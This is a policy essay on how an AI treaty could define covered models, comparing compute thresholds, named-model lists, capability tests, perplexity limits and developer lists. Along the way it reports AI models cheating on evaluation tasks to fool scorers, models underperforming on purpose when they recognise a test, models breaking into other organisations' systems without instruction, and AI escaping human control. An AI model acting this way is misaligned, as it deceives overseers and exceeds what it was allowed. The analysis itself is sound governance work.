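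How cheating is treated can change a result. For example, suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, completes eight honestly, cheats on six and fails six.

| How the evaluator treats cheating | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| By leaving out those attempts | 8 of 14 | 57% |
| As success | 14 of 20 | 70% |

At a threshold of 50 per cent, the model falls outside the class under the first method and inside it under the other two. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when testing whether the model can do the task. But fooling the scorer is another ability that a regulator may want to know about. METR had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so only the lowest of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol is within the range it considers reliable.

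An AI test could specify the software, the computing time per answer and the treatment of cheating, much as the missile annex specifies fuel and wind. Such a specification would be harder to keep up to date, because developers keep finding new ways to get more out of an existing model.

### Who decides, and who has to prove it

The regimes give the decision to different people and ask them for different evidence.

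| Regime | Who decides | Main evidence | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention schedules | Each government, subject to OPCW inspection | Chemical structure | Governments must declare what they have; a government that suspects another must raise the case |
| Stockholm Convention groups | National authorities | Structure, breakdown products or the make-up of a mixture | Depends on national law, though companies hold most of the data |
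| Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act | A criminal court | The identity of the substance and its effect on people | The prosecutor |
| EU AI Act, above 10^25 FLOP | The provider at first, then the Commission if the provider objects | Estimated compute | The provider must show that its model poses no systemic risk |
| EU AI Act, below 10^25 FLOP | The Commission | Seven criteria, including capabilities and reach | The Commission must justify designating the model |

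The burden of proof makes little difference when the evidence is clear, but it can decide an ambiguous case. A molecule with two ethyl groups and a chlorine atom belongs to entry 2.B.10 whoever has to prove it. Under the imaginary 80 per cent threshold, a regulator who had to prove that Astra was covered would have to account for a credible score of 62.7 per cent. If OpenAI had to prove that Astra was not covered, it would have to account for the score of 99.9 per cent.

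There is a strong argument for making AI developers prove that a model is outside the class, because they hold the training records and can run the model under any conditions. Drug sellers also often have information that prosecutors lack, but courts still require prosecutors to prove guilt because the defendant could go to prison. An AI rule can reasonably place the burden of proof on the developer if it leads only to extra testing, but should not if it carries a prison sentence.

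## What an AI treaty could list: named models, training compute or capabilities

What a treaty lists determines what the party with the burden of proof has to prove. Three proposals published since 2023 all rely mainly on a limit on training compute, and none of them names any models. Compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, so the choice of compute has to be judged against the alternatives.

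### Naming the models

A list of names works best for things that already exist. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits on warships and included a table naming the ships to scrap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite the Washington treaty as a precedent for their draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

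An AI treaty could include a similar table of named models. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A list of that length would fit on two pages. A limit on future training would not cover those models, so a treaty needs another way to deal with them. Even a customer who knows nothing about compute could look up a model's name in the table.

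A list of named models would soon be outdated by new ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, counted 17 changes of leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, or about seven a year. If the changes came at even intervals, an annual list published on the day of a change would include the leading model for about seven weeks, then omit it for the 45 weeks until the next edition. No one could rely on the list to cover the most capable model on the market, but it could still be useful during those weeks, because the new leader may be only slightly better than a model already listed.

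### Limiting the compute

A government can apply a compute limit before a model exists, which it can't do with a name or a test result. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict this. They also argue that testing the finished system could come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, a treaty has to control how people use it as well as how they train the next one.

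Inspectors can also find and count the chips that provide compute, because they are physical objects from few suppliers. A numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a description. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, another precedent that the MIRI draft cites.

People who agree that a treaty should use training compute still disagree about the threshold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets one limit for regulation and a higher one for a ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares this proposal with those from Tolga Bilge, Robert Trager and colleagues, and the campaign group PauseAI. A new model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was, would be treated very differently under the various proposals.

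| Proposal | Compute limits (FLOP) | A new model the size of DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Regulation above 10^21, ban above 10^24 | Banned |
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring above 10^22, ban above 10^24 | Banned |
| Bilge | Joint international laboratory above 10^23, ban above 2.5 × 10^25 | Only the joint laboratory could train it |
| Trager and colleagues | Regulation above 10^24 | Regulated |
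| PauseAI | Regulation above 10^25 | Below the compute limit, though PauseAI also counts parameters and expected capabilities |

The drafters of the lower limits set them there because they expect algorithms to improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 2028 would match one of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025. If officials corrected a limit once a year, it would be up to three times too high just before each correction. Two researchers quoted by Scholefield and colleagues suggest a review every couple of months, which would keep the error to about 20 per cent.

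A treaty also has to define the unit of compute, and the two full drafts differ. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^24 8-bit operations, and that operations convert in proportion to their number of bits. Under the MIRI draft, the run counts as 2 × 10^24 operations and is banned. Converted to 32-bit operations, the same run comes to 5 × 10^23, half of Miotti's limit. Read strictly, his definition might not cover 8-bit operations at all.

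### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

Training compute is the closest thing AI has to a structural definition, but it measures only the work that went into training a model. A sarin molecule has the same effects however much work went into making it. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker OpenAI model, so a limit set between the two would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one. By contrast, entry 1.A.1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not exclude sarin and still cover its harmless relatives unless the structure it describes were changed.

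Unlike a listed chemical, a model can also gain abilities after it is listed. Fine-tuning changes its parameters, and new software can let it plan or use tools without changing them. The MIRI draft addresses fine-tuning by banning any further training of older models above 10^23 FLOP. It doesn't regulate better ways of prompting a model, because its definition of AI methods covers only those that alter the parameters.

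The limit on further training applies to each run, so a developer might split 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP into two runs of 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors could stop this, since they have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP, but they would need to recognise the second run as a continuation of the first.

Copying causes more trouble than either of these changes. A government can destroy its whole stock of a nerve agent while inspectors watch. The closest parallel in chemistry to a model's published weights would be a recipe, because people keep copies on their own machines, and Scher and colleagues concede that stopping them from using those copies is not feasible.

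Regulators can use a compute limit to decide which training runs need permission, but not to identify which models are dangerous, so it is more like a limit on factory size than a schedule of poisons.

### How the drafts are written

Miotti drafted full treaty articles, as did Scher and colleagues. Both set their bans at 10^24 FLOP but applied the figure to different acts.

| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
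|---|---|---|
| What the limit forbids | Developing, transferring, possessing or using a larger model | Training a larger model |
| Models already above it | Illegal to keep or use | Legal to use, but with a limit on further training |
| Separate ban | Human-level AI, superintelligence and other highly dangerous AI | Superintelligence |
| Who changes the numbers | A yearly conference, and later an agency | A technical body, subject to a Chinese or American veto |

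Miotti's version covers much more. Each time the conference lowered the limit to keep up with better algorithms, some models that people had lawfully downloaded would become illegal. The MIRI version avoids this but leaves the most capable existing models in use.

Both drafts add a ban on superintelligence as a backstop, and both definitions would be hard to apply. Miotti defines it as AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains. The MIRI draft defines it as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which no laboratory can safely test. The draft therefore includes a legal presumption that any unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The criterion is formally the developer's purpose, but an inspector can apply it by counting computing operations.

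The presumption matters because the draft allows governments to sabotage or bomb AI facilities as a last resort, if they have credible evidence of a violation aimed at superintelligence and the attack is proportionate. A company that trained a fairly ordinary model with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would, on paper, have met the condition about aims, though proportionality ought to protect it. A treaty that can lead to air strikes needs a boundary both sides can measure, which is probably the best argument for using compute in the MIRI draft. A government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain, which is too little time to settle a dispute about what a model can do.

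Developers using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP of training compute would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist. They could not use a new technique until officials added it to the list, even if it were safer, whereas people can sell a new substance until officials add it to a drug schedule.

Research restrictions support the whitelist. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. No schedule of reviews could keep up with another jump like that, so they want to ban research that might produce one. They call the ban regrettable but necessary, and expect it to be controversial.

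The whitelist has no entries yet, and the draft leaves it to later annexes to define AI chips precisely, list chipmaking equipment in full and set out the details of monitoring. Whether a violation had occurred would often depend on these provisions. The missile regime needed several pages to define range and payload, which are simpler than most of what the annexes would have to cover.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a less drastic approach, in which developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Compute would determine only which models are audited, and the auditors would judge the danger. If the threshold were set too low, a developer would therefore face an unnecessary audit but would not automatically lose its model.

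### Listing what a model can do

A capability threshold applies to the ability people are worried about, however the developer produced it. It would cover a small model that can hack into a power station, but not a huge one that can only translate poetry.

AI companies already classify models by capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. Its two levels of concern are High, for a model that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical, for one that could open "unprecedented new pathways". Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are called CB-1 and CB-2.

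Diplomats could borrow the subjects of these categories more easily than their wording. The word "unprecedented" leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it, and at present each company decides whether its own model fits the category it wrote. Companies can also rewrite their categories, as Anthropic did in May 2026, which the parties to a treaty could not allow.

The tests are the other weak point. Scholefield and colleagues report the UK AI Security Institute's view that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. He would like conclusive tests, such as a trial in which some volunteers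 have an AI model's help and others don't.

If he is right, current results are better evidence for exempting a model from a rule than for ruling against it. A treaty could use compute to decide which models need testing, and require no further checks on those that score low. A high score would justify closer checks, but it would be weak evidence for a prison sentence. Even low scores would be less reliable if models recognised a test and underperformed on purpose, which OpenAI lists among the risks it is still learning to measure.

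### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that lies between compute and capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. Its log-perplexity is

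L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_N are those probabilities. A lower score means better prediction. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives several of the scores. The last column converts each one into the model's typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

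| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4, reliable step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| 0.76 | Recent models that solve long-standing open problems in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki suggests shared limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He did not name a first limit or a date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

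A perplexity limit is attractive for a treaty because perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, so the limit would not go out of date as a compute limit does. A developer can also measure perplexity during training and stop before reaching the limit. But critics quickly found problems with using it this way.

Companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to −104 for each. The first divides the passage into 130 tokens and scores 0.80. The second divides it into 160 and scores 0.65, which would put it beyond a limit of 0.68. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, and OpenAI employees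 replied that such an adjustment was easy. Differences in training data would be harder to adjust for. A company whose models had seen a lot of similar code would score better on OpenAI's sample than one whose models had not.

A more serious objection is that the perplexity score covers only pre-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they are almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training, so a perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed most of that progress.

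Developers might also cheat. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a company could worsen its model's perplexity while barely affecting the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to manipulate, but agrees that deliberately worsening perplexity on a known set of text would be simple. Inspectors could keep the text secret, but they would then have to run the measurement themselves.

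Eight days after Pachocki's post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published a broader argument in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". They think even a perfectly aligned system could end up beyond human control, so the limits should rise only as safeguards improve. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they regard perplexity, alongside other tests, as the most promising basis for the thresholds. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea".

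Turning that idea into an entry would take a lot of work. Perplexity compares one model with another, and neither essay's central metric measures how far a model is ahead of people. Someone would have to choose which people to compare models with, on which tasks, and how large a lead to permit. Altman also expects the limits to rise as human capabilities grow. People with AI assistants can already do more than they could alone, so better AI might by itself raise the limit on AI.

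No government has adopted the proposal. Mint reports that Altman has suggested discussing perplexity under the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September. That accord is not legally enforceable.

### Harm and intention

An entry could refer only to what happens, regardless of how the model is built or what it can do. Scholefield and colleagues review a proposal by Cass-Beggs and others to forbid development above a level of "unacceptable risk". Such a definition would cover a small model with an unexpected ability or a new type of AI that needs hardly any compute. But like the imaginary law on sprays "dangerous to bees", it provides no test for deciding which systems it covers.

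A criterion based on purpose is easier to defend. A treaty could forbid anyone to use AI to attack a hospital or make a nerve agent, whatever the model, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids using poisons as weapons even if it doesn't list them.

But AI models, unlike chemicals, can act on their own. The models that broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026 had no instruction to attack those organisations, and their developers had not meant it to happen, so a rule about the user's intention would not have applied. The drafters at MIRI worry mainly about AI escaping human control, which a purpose criterion would not cover.

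### Listing developers instead of models

Another proposal is to regulate companies. A treaty could cover any organisation that spends more than a set amount on AI research, and the duties would apply to everything it does, including models it never releases. Officials would not have to decide whether a fine-tuned model is new, because the developer would be responsible either way. California already places its heaviest duties on developers with large revenues, but only if they also develop a large model.

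Several of the safeguards people want concern the developer as well as its models. A company protects its weights from theft through its staff and buildings, and the security and governance audits that Scholefield and colleagues recommend examine the company as much as the model. Rules for developers can also cover research. Stein-Perlman objects to limits on individual models because a company would keep discovering better algorithms while it waited, and someone might steal them.

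The leading AI developers are few enough to list. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have on the order of 5,000 researchers. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of that many people, though they could not interview every programmer in the world.

Listing developers by how much they spend stops working once other people have their models. If a regulated company publishes a model's weights, a group of ten people can remove the safeguards while spending too little to be covered. A spending test also depends on honest accounts, which a secret military laboratory doesn't publish. A treaty would need to cover government laboratories explicitly and add some rule for models held by anyone other than their developer. Listing developers therefore seems a good addition to a compute limit, but relying on it alone seems risky.

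### A worked entry for cyberattacks

Suppose governments want to control models that can break into computer networks. They agree that whoever holds a controlled model must protect its weights, check who uses it and report attacks. A short hybrid entry might read:

1. A model is controlled if it can take over at least five of the ten simulated company networks in the annex without human help.
2. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as controlled until the technical body tests it and it scores below five.
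3. The technical body may name any other model, which then counts as controlled until a test clears it.
4. The technical body publishes the names of the models it has designated or cleared. Paragraph 1 prevails over this list, but nobody is punished for relying on a clearance before the body withdraws it.

The annex would set out the software, the time allowed and the treatment of cheating.

Heron, the invented model trained with 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, is controlled at first because of its compute. When the technical body tests it, Heron takes over three networks, and the body clears it. The entry has worked well so far, because the compute figure identified a model worth testing and the test spared Heron's developer, Alder, unnecessary duties.

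The second model, Wren, is the student trained on Heron's text in the earlier distillation example. The small company that trained it then fine-tunes it to attack networks, and it could take over seven of the ten. Paragraph 1 therefore covers Wren from its first day, but its training used far too little compute to trigger a test, and the technical body doesn't know it exists. If the company publishes the weights, the body may learn about Wren only after an attack, when thousands of people have copies. Adding Wren to the list then would inform those people that they have a listed model, but it wouldn't remove their copies.

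Heron also becomes a problem a year later, when someone releases software that lets it keep notes and try several lines of attack at once. It can now take over six networks, even though its weights have not changed.

| | Heron at launch | Heron with new software | Wren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.03 × 10^25 | 1.03 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| Networks it can take over | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Does paragraph 1 cover it? | No | Yes | Yes |
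| Does anything require a test? | Yes | No, because of the clearance | No |

The treaty could make clearances expire after six months, which would reduce the second problem but require more testing. Alder's customers would also be less certain about a model they had built into their products.

Chance would cause some errors even with perfect software. Suppose another model has a 60 per cent chance of taking over each network, so it should average six out of ten. It would still score four or less in about one test in six. If its developer could ask for three tests and submit the lowest score, the model's chance of clearance would rise to 42 per cent. The annex must therefore specify who runs the test and how many attempts count. A hundred networks would give a steadier result than ten, but somebody would have to build them, and replace them once developers had trained their models on them.

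The entry also covers people who defend computer systems, as the original export control on intrusion software did. The duties here are light enough for a security company to meet, but an outright ban would need an exemption for defensive work.

Lowering the figure in paragraph 2 to 10^23 FLOP would require Wren to be tested, but the technical body would also have to test many small models that could not break into anything. The technical body could instead let developers of smaller models run a short screening test themselves and send in only the models that did well. Wren's makers might lie about the result, but prosecutors would find that lie easier to prove than what the company had intended Wren to do.
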